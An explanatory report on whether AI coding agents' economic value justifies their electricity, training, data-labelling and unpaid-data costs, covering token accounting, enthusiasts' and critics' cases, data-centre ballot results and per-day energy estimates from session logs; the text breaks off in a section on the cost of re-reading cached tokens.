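# Whether the economic benefits of AI coding tools justify their energy and data-labelling costs

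## What AI coding tools are and what it takes to make and run them

AI coding tools are programs that write, change and test software by following instructions in ordinary language. Each is built around a large language model, a program that a company trains on a very large body of text and code until it can continue a passage with plausible next words. The best-known tools include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code (from the company Anthropic) and Codex (from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT). Employers and independent programmers pay for them, hoping to produce more software in the same hours. Making and running the tools requires electricity, specialised chips, text and code that other people wrote, and the paid work of people who write and grade examples for the models to learn from. People disagree about whether the extra software is worth those inputs, and much of the dispute is about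 how the tools work and which costs to include.

### From finishing a line to finishing a task

GitHub, which runs a website where many programmers store and share their code, launched Copilot in June 2021 (GitHub, 2021). Copilot suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. It ran on Codex, an OpenAI model whose training data included a large share of public source code. OpenAI has since reused the name Codex for its coding agent.

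*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) dates the next stage, chat, to 2022, when ChatGPT let programmers describe a problem, get an answer and paste the code in by hand. It dates agents to 2024, when the commercial product Devin and the academic system SWE-agent appeared.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task by itself in many steps. *Agentic Much?* (2026) defines it as a language model "running in a loop with tool access", working towards a goal. Its tools let it search the project, open and change files, and run commands. A completion tool typically sees only the file the programmer has open, as Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* points out, while an agent can look through the whole project and run its tests. Agents already contribute to real projects on a large scale. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) cites a count by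 Li and colleagues of over 456,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) that five leading agents opened within six months.

### One task, step by step

Models process text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. Anthropic's *Pricing* estimates that a token is about three quarters of an English word. AI companies measure and bill usage in tokens. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. It requires computing capacity, or compute, mostly on specialised chips in data centres.

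Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* describes how a programmer's request to fix one failing test leads to five requests to the model. The model only reads and writes text. A program called the harness runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. The table shows the same five requests, with round token counts chosen for illustration.

| Request | What the harness adds | New tokens | Tokens sent | What the model writes back |
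|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standing instructions, list of tools, the programmer's message | 20,000 | 20,000 | A command to open the test file |
| 2 | The test file | 3,000 | 23,000 | A command to open the code under test |
| 3 | The code file | 5,000 | 28,000 | A plan for the repair and an edit |
| 4 | Confirmation of the edit | 500 | 28,500 | A command to run the tests |
| 5 | The test results | 1,500 | 30,000 | A short report that the test passes |

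If the test still failed, the agent would send the results back to the model and keep editing and testing until the test passed or the agent stopped.

The "tokens sent" column grows because the model keeps no memory between requests. As Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains, the harness therefore resends the instructions, the programmer's messages, every file opened so far and every result with each request. This accumulated text is called the context. In the example, the five requests total 129,500 tokens, although only 30,000 are new. By comparison, a chat answer to a short question might use a few hundred tokens of input and a few hundred of output.

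The gap between the tokens sent and the new text grows quickly as tasks get longer. If every step adds *a* tokens to the context, after *n* steps the harness has sent *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens in total, while the new text comes to *a* × *n*. At 1,000 tokens a step, a hundred steps add 100,000 tokens of new text and require about 5 million tokens of input.

AI companies reduce this work with caching. The server keeps the results of processing the unchanged beginning of a request and reuses them next time. The reused text counts as cached tokens. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that, with caching, the work of running the model in OpenAI's agent grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of with its square. Cached tokens still take some work, because the chips read the stored context for every token of the answer. Estimates of the electricity used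 in a coding session therefore depend heavily on how cached tokens are counted. When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces the older part with a summary.

Measured sessions follow the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with eight leading models on 500 real software problems from GitHub, four times per problem. The agent used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and most of them were input. This ratio is rough because the conversations date from 2023, before models wrote out long chains of reasoning, and agents now take on longer jobs too. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 30% of the agent's steps were spent on searching and reading, 34% on making the repair, 17% on testing, and the rest on setting up and finishing.

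Using more tokens did not reliably produce better results. On average, the most expensive of the four runs on a problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and success rates levelled off in the more expensive runs. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the extra token use to agents repeatedly opening and editing the same files. A token count is therefore a fair guide to the resources a session used, but not to what it produced.

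Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed one engineer's ten-week log of Claude Code use, which totalled 992 million tokens. Cached tokens made up 94.8% of the total, or about 260 for every token the models wrote. Requests re-read an average of about 70,000 cached tokens in the first tenth of a session and 372,000 in the last tenth. Even requests for explanations, most of which involved no tools, used a median of 182,000 tokens because each one sent the whole session again. This engineer's habits may be unusual, and starting each task in a fresh session would have reduced the re-reading, but the same mechanism applies to anyone who keeps a long session open.

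Token prices reflect how much computing each type of token requires. Writing occupies the chips for longer per token than reading does, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million cached tokens for the company's strongest generally available model. A cached token therefore costs a fortieth as much as a fresh input token, compared with a tenth on most of Anthropic's older models. At the one-tenth rate, Bai and colleagues found that cached tokens were the largest expense at every stage of a task.

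### What goes into a model

Training is the computing that produces a model, and it happens in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the first stage, pre-training, as needing large amounts of data and computing power. The developer feeds the model an immense number of examples, and the model learns the patterns in them over weeks or months, running on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

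For a coding model, those examples are web text and public code. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), datasets available through GitHub, and pages that the company's crawler collected between March 2024 and July 2026. Anthropic also used licensed and privately obtained data, printed texts, text generated by other models, and chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it. The summary doesn't give each source's share, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the model's skill comes from unpaid public code.

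Post-training, the later stages of training, turns a model that continues text into one that does useful work. It needs less compute than pre-training but far more human labour. Much of that labour is data labelling, which is paid work that produces training material. In one method, people write example solutions, and the company trains the model on them. In another, people compare answers, and the training rewards the kind they preferred. A third method uses tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. It suits code well because a program can run the tests without human involvement. AI companies collect such tasks into training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises by trial and error. People still design many of the tasks and checks, although material generated by other models is replacing some of this labour.

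Chips and electricity run through every stage, from the first pass over the web text to the last reply to a user.

### Costs paid once and costs paid with every use

A company pays once per model for data collection, labelling and training, however many people use it. Inference costs recur because each agent request uses chip time and electricity, and a hundred-step task uses far more of both than a chat answer.

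Chips and buildings fit neither heading neatly, because they last for several years and serve both training and inference, so an accountant has to spread their cost over both. The costs of making a model also recur. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies often update a released model by further fine-tuning, which saves them from repeating the full pre-training. They also replace whole models. Anthropic has already followed Claude Fable 5 with versions 5.1 and 5.2. The shorter a model's working life, the fewer tasks its development cost is spread over.

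### Counting benefits and costs

The benefit of a coding tool is the value of the extra output: what programmers produce with the tool beyond what the same hours would have yielded without it. Call this value V and the price of the tool P. For the buyer,

**buyer's net benefit = V − P**

The price cancels out when the gains to society are added up, because it only moves money from the buyer to the seller. Let R be the value of the resources used to supply the tool, such as electricity, chips and the working hours of engineers and labellers. The seller gains P − R and the buyer gains V − P, which add up to V − R. The net benefit to society is this sum minus any external cost, E, which falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. The standard example is climate damage from the power stations that supply a data centre.

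**society's net benefit = V − R − E**

Using the same V in both formulas is a simplification. Software that is free to use can be worth much more to the public than to the company that paid for the tool. Some output mainly takes customers from a rival, so society gains less than the company does.

R can mean two different amounts. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and average cost is the total cost, development included, divided by all units. Take an invented company that spends $100 million on making a model. Each task that the model then carries out uses $0.50 of chip time and electricity and causes $0.05 of climate damage, and customers run 200 million tasks before a newer model replaces it. The marginal cost of a task is $0.50. The average cost is $1.00, because each task also carries $0.50 of the development bill. If the company charges $0.80 and the average task is worth $3.00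 to the customer, the account per task looks like this:

| Who | Calculation | Net benefit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | $3.00 − $0.80 | $2.20 |
| Seller | $0.80 − $1.00 | −$0.20 |
| Everyone else | −$0.05 | −$0.05 |
| Society | $3.00 − $1.00 − $0.05 | $1.95 |

The seller is losing money, but society is still well ahead. A profitable tool may also harm outsiders more than it benefits its buyers and seller combined.

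Average cost matters for judging whether the model was worth making. If the 200 million tasks had been worth only $0.70 each, society would have lost $0.35 on each one, or $70 million in all. Once the model exists, the decision to run one more task depends on marginal cost. A task worth $0.70 is worth running because it costs only $0.55 in resources and climate damage, even though a customer charged $0.80 will not run it.

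Subscriptions can instead encourage too much use. An extra task within a monthly plan's limits costs the customer nothing, so the customer has reason to run a task worth 10 cents even if it uses 55 cents' worth of resources. In this example, increasing use to 400 million tasks lowers the average cost per task from $1.00 to $0.75 because the development cost is spread over more tasks. But climate damage stays at $0.05 per task, so the total doubles from $10 million to $20 million.

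## Three answers to whether the tools are worth their cost

Estimates of V, R and E (the value of the extra software, the resources that supply it and the harm to outsiders) vary so much that people can reach opposite verdicts on the same tool. Many users, and the companies that sell the tools, think the value is so large that the costs barely matter. Sceptics think the value is smaller than it looks and the real cost is higher than the price. Others accept that buyers benefit overall, but object that part of the cost falls on the people who label the data, wrote the code used for training or live beside the data centres. Few writers hold any of these views in pure form.

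### The benefits far exceed the costs

Simon Couch, a software developer, usually runs two or three copies of Claude Code at once. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, went through his own session logs and estimated that a median working day took about 1,300 Wh, roughly an extra run of the dishwasher, and $15 to $20 of tokens. Sums like this one are the starting point of the case for the tools, which runs as follows:

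1. The electricity for a day's work with coding agents costs very little beside the developer's pay.
2. Labelling and training are expensive, but millions of users share the bill.
3. Developers produce much more of value with the tools than without them.
4. Firms see the gain in their own work, which is why they keep buying more.

The first premise is easy to check roughly. At an assumed 20 cents per kWh, Couch's day of electricity costs about 26 cents. A developer on $125,000 a year earns $500 a day over 250 working days. The tokens cost some 60 to 80 times as much as the electricity, but that is still only 3% or 4% of the developer's daily pay, so a lasting 4% gain in useful output would cover them.

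Couch draws a more guarded conclusion. He writes that an extra dishwasher run each day, or a second refrigerator, "would make me think twice". He doubts that the amount is large enough to make him use agents less, but it did lead him to donate to groups working for clean energy. He wants AI companies to publish the figures he had to guess, and he admits that his position is awkward because he writes software that helps other people use language models. His estimate covers running the models but not training them, and he doesn't estimate the value of what the agents produced. Willison's *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (2026), a short post that sent many programmers to Couch's, repeats the dishwasher comparison without adding a verdict.

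Trey Hunner, who teaches Python programming, converted Couch's figure into carbon dioxide in February 2026. In *On the enviromental impact of using LLMs for writing code*, Hunner estimates that a day of heavy agent use produces about 1.6% of the average American's daily emissions, or about as much as a seventh of a beef burger. Hunner calls one person's effect on the climate "relatively small" and would rather people ate less meat and dairy.

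Hunner accepts that the tools are cheap for one user to run but still worries about their effects on other people. Hunner thinks climate change needs collective remedies, above all a tax on emissions, but doesn't expect the United States to adopt one soon. Data centres cluster in a few places, so they can strain a local electricity grid even where their share of world demand is small. Hunner compares them to the pig farms of eastern North Carolina, whose waste lagoons cause serious problems for people nearby. Hunner also worries about lost jobs and the use of other people's intellectual property.

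The companies' executives make larger claims. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the OpenAI chief executive's reply to complaints about power use: "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human." According to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Would Like To Remind You That Humans Use a Lot* (2026), Altman counted the 20 years of life and food it takes before a person becomes smart, and thought that AI had "probably already caught up" on energy per question answered. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a programmer has already grown up and eats whether or not an agent writes the code, so the agent's electricity is additional. The relevant measure is how much extra work each extra kilowatt-hour produces. Altman conceded that worry about AI's total consumption is fair, and called for a rapid move to nuclear, wind and solar power.

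Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that produce the tokens, focuses on output instead. Fortune (2026) quotes his proposal to give each engineer tokens worth about half of base pay "so that they could be amplified 10 times". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he'd be "deeply alarmed"* gives the same ratio in dollars: a developer on $500,000 should use at least $250,000 of tokens a year. Huang compares one who doesn't to a chip designer who insists on paper and pencil. At that level of spending, the tools are no longer cheap compared with a developer's pay, and an employer would need 50% more output to break even. Huang's case therefore depends on his prediction of a tenfold gain.

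Neither Couch nor Hunner puts a price on labelling. The claim that it costs each user little assumes that labelling is a one-off cost for each model. The research firm Sacra counts about 40 million smaller customers at Anthropic alone. If Anthropic spent, for illustration, $1 billion on labelling, that would come to $25 for each of them. Labellers could still be poorly paid, so a low cost per user doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair.

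The evidence that firms keep buying more is strong. Sacra puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning that customers from a year ago now spend around nine times as much. Curiosity alone hardly explains such a large rise. But 许, in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, a Chinese account of a discussion at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that spending on Anthropic averages less than 0.1% of total costs at the Fortune 500 companies among its customers. A firm can let such a small expense grow for a long time before anyone checks what it brings in. The figures also cover every use of Anthropic's models, not just coding.

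This case depends most on the premise that developers produce more of value with the tools. If they don't, the $15 a day buys nothing, and the small amount spent on electricity is wasted too. Rising sales are only indirect evidence that they do. The electricity estimate has plenty of room for error. Even if Couch were wrong by a factor of ten, his power would still cost under $3 a day. The labelling estimate has similar room for error.

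### The costs are not justified

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter on the technology industry's finances, has argued since September 2024 that AI companies sell at a heavy loss and will have to raise their prices. Zitron compares this to subprime lending in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, and concludes in *AI's Brokenomics* (June 2026) that generative AI "is not a tool with value remotely commensurate with its costs". Glyph Lefkowitz, a programmer who maintains open-source software (code that anyone may use and change), focuses on energy and craft. In *but what about video games?* (2026), Lefkowitz argues that running a coding model on your own computer is worse than gaming on it.

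Together their case has four parts:

1. Firms spend heavily on the tools and can't point to results that match.
2. The usual sums leave out defects, lost skill and code that nobody on the team understands.
3. The energy use keeps recurring, because agents run for long periods and companies keep training new models.
4. Investors' money holds prices below cost, so brisk sales show little about what the tools are worth.

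Uber, which spent its annual token budget in a single quarter, is Zitron's main example of missing results. Its chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said that more was perhaps getting shipped, but that it was hard to connect the usage figures with more useful features for customers: "That link is not there yet, right?" Zitron also cites Cisco's president, Jeetu Patel, who said that at scale tokens cost far more than the value they generate, and Meta, which urged its staff to use AI and within weeks was planning to limit their tokens. Macdonald's remark is more telling because it is more careful. He said that Uber can't measure its gain, which doesn't mean there was none.

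For the wider economy, *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) relies on Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Slok wrote in October 2026 that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech", since revenue per worker was rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. But revenue per worker reflects every use of AI and everything else the companies do. Programmers are a small part of the staff at most of them, so a real gain in software teams could leave revenue per worker unchanged.

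Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes Altman, whose own company sells AI tools, calling companies' concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far". It also reports a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% put their cost savings from AI below 10%. That counts against the grander promises made for AI, but it doesn't show that companies lost money, because a saving of 8% can still exceed what a company paid for the tool. The survey also wasn't confined to coding.

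Lefkowitz lists harms that don't appear on any bill: de-skilling (programmers losing abilities they no longer practise), comprehension debt (a growing stock of code that nobody has taken the time to understand), security defects, time wasted on solutions that don't work, and designs limited to what the model can handle. Zitron also worries about de-skilling, arguing in *Why Are We Still Doing This?* that people who let a model write all their code stop developing software and stop learning how to. These harms should be counted, since a defect that takes a day to find next year reduces the value of the code written today. But neither writer estimates their size, so their arguments can't show that the harms outweigh the gains.

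Lefkowitz's energy argument includes two things that Couch's estimate left out, the length of the jobs and the training of the models. A game stops using the graphics chip when the player stops, but an agent that checks its own work can go on for days. The example is a rough first version of a piece of graphics software that took three weeks of Claude's time, "day and night". Lefkowitz also refuses to treat training as money already spent. Programming changes all the time, so a useful model needs updating at least every few months, and people who use the current one give companies a reason to train the next. On this view, even someone who runs a free model on a home computer bears some responsibility for the training that large companies did first.

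Both points are sound but limited. Lefkowitz's estimate of the amounts is much less certain. Lefkowitz writes that training probably takes more power than the whole internet, but admits that the industry's secrecy makes rigour impossible. Three weeks of running time is also hard to judge without knowing how long a person would have needed for the same work. If a programmer would have taken six months, the agent may have been the cheaper way to get the software, but if the rough version is thrown away, all of its electricity was wasted.

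Zitron's argument about price starts from a test by SemiAnalysis. A subscriber who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit could get tokens that would cost $8,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or $14,000 at OpenAI's. Zitron has also worked out what would happen if such subscribers had to pay by the token, using an invented firm with 100 engineers:

| Way of paying | Cost per year | Share of a $12.5 million salary bill |
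|---|---|---|
| $200 monthly plan each | $240,000 | 2% |
| $10 of tokens per engineer per day | $365,000 | 3% |
| $25 of tokens per engineer per day | $912,500 | 7% |
| $40 of tokens per engineer per day | $1,460,000 | 12% |

Zitron counts all 365 days of the year. With 250 working days, the last row falls to $1 million, or 8%. Couch's $15 to $20 a day suggests that the middle rows are realistic for heavy users. Zitron expects many customers to leave rather than pay on these terms. He points out that they could also no longer predict their bills, since nobody knows beforehand how many tokens a task will take.

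Critics and companies disagree, however, about the gap between list prices and costs. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, cites the margin in the company's share prospectus. At that margin, $8,000 of tokens would cost about $1,200 to supply, which is still six times the subscription, but only for a customer who uses every token allowed. Zitron replies that such margins leave out training, which a company must keep paying for. That objection is reasonable, but the company's overall result partly answers it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, gives third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, so the loss in the title is about 3% of sales. Zitron (2026), in *Running Dry*, expects a reckoning at OpenAI too, writing that "all of this ends when the money runs out". OpenAI had sought $30 billion from investors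 and raised $11 billion.

A purchase shows that a tool is worth more to the buyer than its price. It shows that the tool is worth more than the resources it uses only if the price covers those resources. So if investors are paying a large part of the bill, the sellers lose their main evidence that the tools are worth their cost, but this doesn't show that the tools are worthless.

For the same reason, this case can't rest on price alone. It also depends on the claim that the gains are small, which is its weakest point. In Zitron's most expensive row, an engineer's tokens cost 12% of salary, so a firm whose engineers produced 30% more useful software would still be well ahead. Proof of a lasting gain of that size, after deducting the time spent on review and repairs, would defeat the argument even if all its claims about subsidies were true.

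### Buyers gain and other people pay

In Prospect's *An AI-enabled world isn't inevitable* (2025), a professor who hadn't written computer code for years describes trying it that summer with Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Some of the solutions were bad, and at one point the assistant suggested paying $29 to call Google's technical support, but the job took a few hours, about a tenth of the time it would have taken unaided. The professor then asks what people should be willing to spend on such gains, and counts more than money, using the "triple bottom line" of the sustainability advocate John Elkington, who wanted companies to consider people and the planet alongside profit. The professor calls the calculation "shockingly difficult" because companies keep their energy figures secret.

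Someone can hold that the professor's time saving was real and still object to how it came about. The objection has this shape:

1. The tools may well be worth their price to the people who buy them.
2. Part of the cost falls on people who aren't party to the sale, including data workers, authors of the scraped code and text, and residents near data centres.
3. Most of these people had little chance to refuse or to bargain.
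4. A gain to the buyer doesn't make up for a loss to somebody else who gets nothing in return.

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025), Nikhil Kandpal and Colin Raffel of the University of Toronto argue that payment to the people who wrote the training text should be the largest item in a model's budget. They reason that paying people to write the text from scratch would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training, by a deliberately low estimate. Publishers and platforms such as Reddit have signed licensing deals, but most of the text comes from people who receive nothing. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away, though the paper cites evidence that AI companies routinely ignore the request. Kandpal and Raffel admit that at today's scale only the wealthiest companies could pay even their low rates, and that nobody has a working method for finding out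 who wrote a given page and paying them.

Many programmers publish their code under licences such as MIT and BSD, which let anyone reuse it for any purpose. Kandpal and Raffel grant that this permission arguably lessens the duty to pay the programmers. A programmer might answer that both licences require copies of the code to keep the author's notice, and that people who chose these licences years ago weren't thinking of a machine that would compete for their work.

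Copying a program leaves its author with the original, so unpaid code adds nothing to R, but it changes who benefits. Society as a whole loses only if the copying leads authors to stop publishing, which would leave a smaller supply of good code for people and for training the next generation of models. The cost of rewriting all the text is therefore a poor measure of the harm, though it gives a sense of how much work the companies obtained without paying.

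Kandpal and Raffel cite a 2023 report that data workers earn between $1 and $50 an hour for labelling of all kinds. The range is too wide to support a general conclusion. It may well include image taggers who earn $1 an hour and programmers who earn $50, and only the programmers would have much to do with coding tools.

Refusal is easiest to document among residents near data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. The side that wanted limits won 40 of them, according to Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

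| Decision | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month pause | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules, votes on large projects or financial guarantees | 5 | Ohio (4), Wisconsin |
| Approved a non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected rezoning, a permitted use or terms for a project | 6 | Ohio (5), Nevada |
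| Rejected a non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a review requirement for developers | 1 | North Dakota |

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. Some of the winning measures set precise limits. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw more than 20 megawatts of power or need more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 proposals to restrict construction, but 13 of them asked voters to permit or endorse it, and the voters declined.

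Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs and local control among voters' concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, reports that overall, 77% of voters rejected data centre development, and that citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time" on the doorstep. Mahoney describes the votes as part of a longer struggle over polluting industry in Black neighbourhoods, including the fight over a data centre in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI.

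The results deserve some caution. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, and 9 of the 41 were non-binding. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so these towns aren't a fair sample of the country. The votes also concerned data centres in general, which serve streaming, search and much else besides coding. They are good evidence that residents think they are getting a bad deal, but they don't measure how much a data centre adds to residents' bills.

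The votes also complicate the claim that people outside the sale have no say, because residents voted where a ballot was held. Authors and data workers have no comparable say, and a company that loses a vote in Ohio can look for a county that doesn't hold one.

Whether any of this counts against the tools depends partly on a moral question that economists have argued over since the 1930s. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do. An agent's task easily passes if it is worth $2 more to a firm than it costs and does 5 cents of harm to people near a power station. Someone who thinks the neighbours are entitled to their 5 cents, or to refuse it, will say that the payment is still due, and that not paying is worse when the money is so easily found.

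The objection would fail if the tools imposed no costs on others, meaning that data workers earned more than they could elsewhere, authors lost nothing by the copying, and data centres covered their full cost to the local grid. If only one of these were true, the objection would still hold for the other two groups. A person who accepts the Kaldor–Hicks test can agree with every fact in the objection and still call the tools worth their cost, though most such people would see no harm in compensating the losers as well.

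### Where the answers part

Seven points are in dispute. Enthusiasts and sceptics disagree mainly about output, quality and price, which can be measured. Clear results would settle most of their disagreement but do little to resolve the question of who bears the costs.

- The energy for a unit of work is uncertain because the estimates count different things. Couch counts a developer's day and Lefkowitz an agent's weeks, and neither divides the electricity by the amount of finished, usable software.
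- Total demand can become large even if each user's share stays small. Cheaper tokens encourage more use. Zitron objects that the rebound effect doesn't apply when companies cut prices to keep customers instead of passing on gains in efficiency, but a customer who sees a lower price has the same reason to use more.
- Labour looks cheap when divided among millions of users. Critics ask instead what the person doing the labelling earns in an hour, and under what conditions.
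- With unpaid data, people disagree about whether there is a cost at all. Open licences, copyright and the effect on future writing all bear on the answer.
- Output is the point on which the enthusiasts' case depends most. The measure that matters is useful software, and counts of lines, pull requests or tokens can all rise without it.
- Quality decides how much of the extra output is real. Defects and unread code lower its value later, and lost skill may do so for years, so a study that ends when the code is accepted will miss them.
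- Price matters to the buyer's sum directly. For everyone else it matters as evidence, since sales at a price below cost can't show that the tools are worth the resources they use.

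## How much electricity a day of AI-assisted coding uses

No AI company has published how much electricity its coding agent uses. The public estimates come from a few people who multiplied the token counts in session logs by an assumed energy per token. Their estimates for a day of regular use range from about 0.2 kWh to nearly 6 kWh, partly because some people give agents far more work than others. Much of the remaining difference comes from the energy assumed for re-reading cached tokens, which nobody outside the AI companies knows.

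### Why the figures for one chat answer don't carry over

In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 Wh, and Sam Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. Researchers using other data got similar results. In *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2026) estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for a query to a leading model run at large scale. In *TokWatt*, Bahi (2026) compiled an open database of 134 published estimates, five of which, from different groups, put an ordinary chatbot answer between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh.

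Estimates of electricity use depend on what they count. Bahi checks whether each estimate includes the chips that run the model, the rest of the server, machines that stand idle in case of heavy demand, cooling and power losses in the building, and the manufacture of the hardware. Google's estimate is 0.24 Wh when it counts everything except manufacture and 0.10 Wh when it counts only the busy chips. Altman didn't say what his 0.34 Wh covers. Of the 132 estimates in the database that give an energy value, 127 include the chips but only one fully includes idle machines.

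Energy measurements of AI agents can miss nearly all of the energy used if they cover only part of the system. *Energy per Successful Goal* (Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on agents whose model ran in a separate server program on the graphics chip. Metering only the agent's own program captured 4.7 to 6.1% of the energy that a task used.

Energy figures for chat prompts, even well-measured ones, don't apply to coding agents, because a chat answer is usually one short request, whereas a prompt to an agent sets off a string of long ones. Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at the payments company Stripe, counted these requests over eight weeks for The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). His 1,138 prompts to Claude Code led to more than 14,000 requests to the model, about 12 per prompt. At Google's rate for a chat prompt, those prompts would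 have used about 0.3 kWh. Hausfather estimates from the tokens that they used 170 kWh, roughly 600 times as much.

### Counting the tokens

Claude Code records the number of tokens of each kind in every request. A user can estimate the electricity a session uses by multiplying the session total for each kind by an assumed energy per token and adding the results.

Token counts are the reliable part of the estimate, but mistakes are still possible. The program writes the same usage figures on several lines of the log, and Hausfather found that adding up every line would overstate the tokens about 2.2 times. Claude, which helped with the analysis, also doubled the total at first because the log files were stored twice. Tokens can be undercounted when an agent hands part of a job to a helper agent. Vartziotis and colleagues found that the main log included only a tenth of the tokens those helpers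 used, although correcting this raised their energy estimate by just 5%.

The energy per token is much less certain. Couch started with an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that a query to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 of output takes 40 Wh. To divide this between reading and writing, he assumed that energy follows price. Anthropic charged five times as much for output as for input, so if a million input tokens take *r* watt-hours, a million output tokens take 5*r*:

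**0.1 × *r* + 0.00053 × 5*r* = 40 Wh, which gives *r* ≈ 390 Wh**

Output then uses 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Cached tokens cost a tenth as much as ordinary input, so he assigned them 39 Wh. New text that the server stores for reuse costs a quarter more than ordinary input, so he assigned it 490 Wh.

The table applies these numbers to Couch's median session, which had 24 requests and 592,439 tokens. Couch doesn't report how many tokens were of each kind, so the table uses the proportions that Vartziotis and colleagues found in their engineer's log.

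| Kind of token | Tokens | Wh per million | Energy (Wh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached | 561,000 | 39 | 21.9 |
| New input, stored for reuse | 29,000 | 490 | 14.2 |
| New input, not stored | 100 | 390 | 0.0 |
| Output | 2,200 | 1,950 | 4.3 |
| Total | 592,300 | | 40.4 |

Couch's own result is 41 Wh, equivalent to about 138 chat queries at 0.3 Wh each. Cached tokens use the least energy each, but they account for more than half the total because there are so many of them.

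Every row depends on the assumption about price, which Couch calls "pretty silly". Companies set prices for business reasons, and the true ratio between reading and writing changes with the length of the context. He also chose the most pessimistic of three possible starting points. Using Epoch AI's estimate for a 10,000-token query would make every figure in the table about half as large. Hardware and software have also improved since 2024, and Google says the energy used by its median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. However, Opus 4.5, the model Couch mostly used, is probably larger than GPT-4o, which would increase its energy use.

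### Two people's logs

Couch used a median of 1.3 kWh per working day, about as much as 32 of his median sessions, which suggests that a few long sessions used most of the electricity.

Couch also checked his estimate against one for the whole company. His $17.50 of tokens a day worked out to about 75 Wh per dollar. At that rate, Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, implies about 85 MW for running its models. Josh You of Epoch AI had estimated more than 80 MW from Anthropic's data-centre capacity. The match is reassuring but loose, since You's figure is a lower limit and Couch's assumes that every customer gets the same energy per dollar.

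Hausfather used far more. The median session used about 0.6 kWh for more than a hundred requests and around 10 million tokens, and the average day used 3.0 kWh. On the heaviest day, several agents worked in parallel on a large analysis of geographical data and used about 11 kWh. The average covers all 56 days, including weekends, so a working day probably used more. The log also includes axolotl-themed games that Hausfather made with a daughter, so not all of it is professional coding.

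Couch and Hausfather differ mainly in how much they used their agents. Couch's median session works out at 69 Wh per million tokens and Hausfather's eight weeks at 53 Wh, but Hausfather's median session had about 17 times as many tokens. Hausfather ran the eight weeks of tokens through three published methods, one of them Couch's, and varied the assumed energy of a cached token from 1% to 25% of that of a fresh input token. The results ranged from about 70 to 330 kWh for the eight weeks, or 1.2 to 5.9 kWh a day. The same limits would put the session in the table between 21 and 73 Wh.

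Bahi uses these two accounts to set reference values of 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent, 321 Wh for a coding session and 2,150 Wh for a developer's day. The first comes from Hausfather alone. The other two are midpoints between Couch's and Hausfather's figures, and the session value averages 41 and 600 Wh, which differ by a factor of about 15. Bahi calls them the least certain values in the database. The 2,150 Wh figure comes from the logs of two people who both describe themselves as unusually heavy users, so the average programmer with an AI tool probably uses less.

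### What re-reading a cached token costs

With caching, the chips don't have to process old text again, but *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes how they still use all of it to generate each new token. The energy used for each cached token therefore increases as the model writes more.

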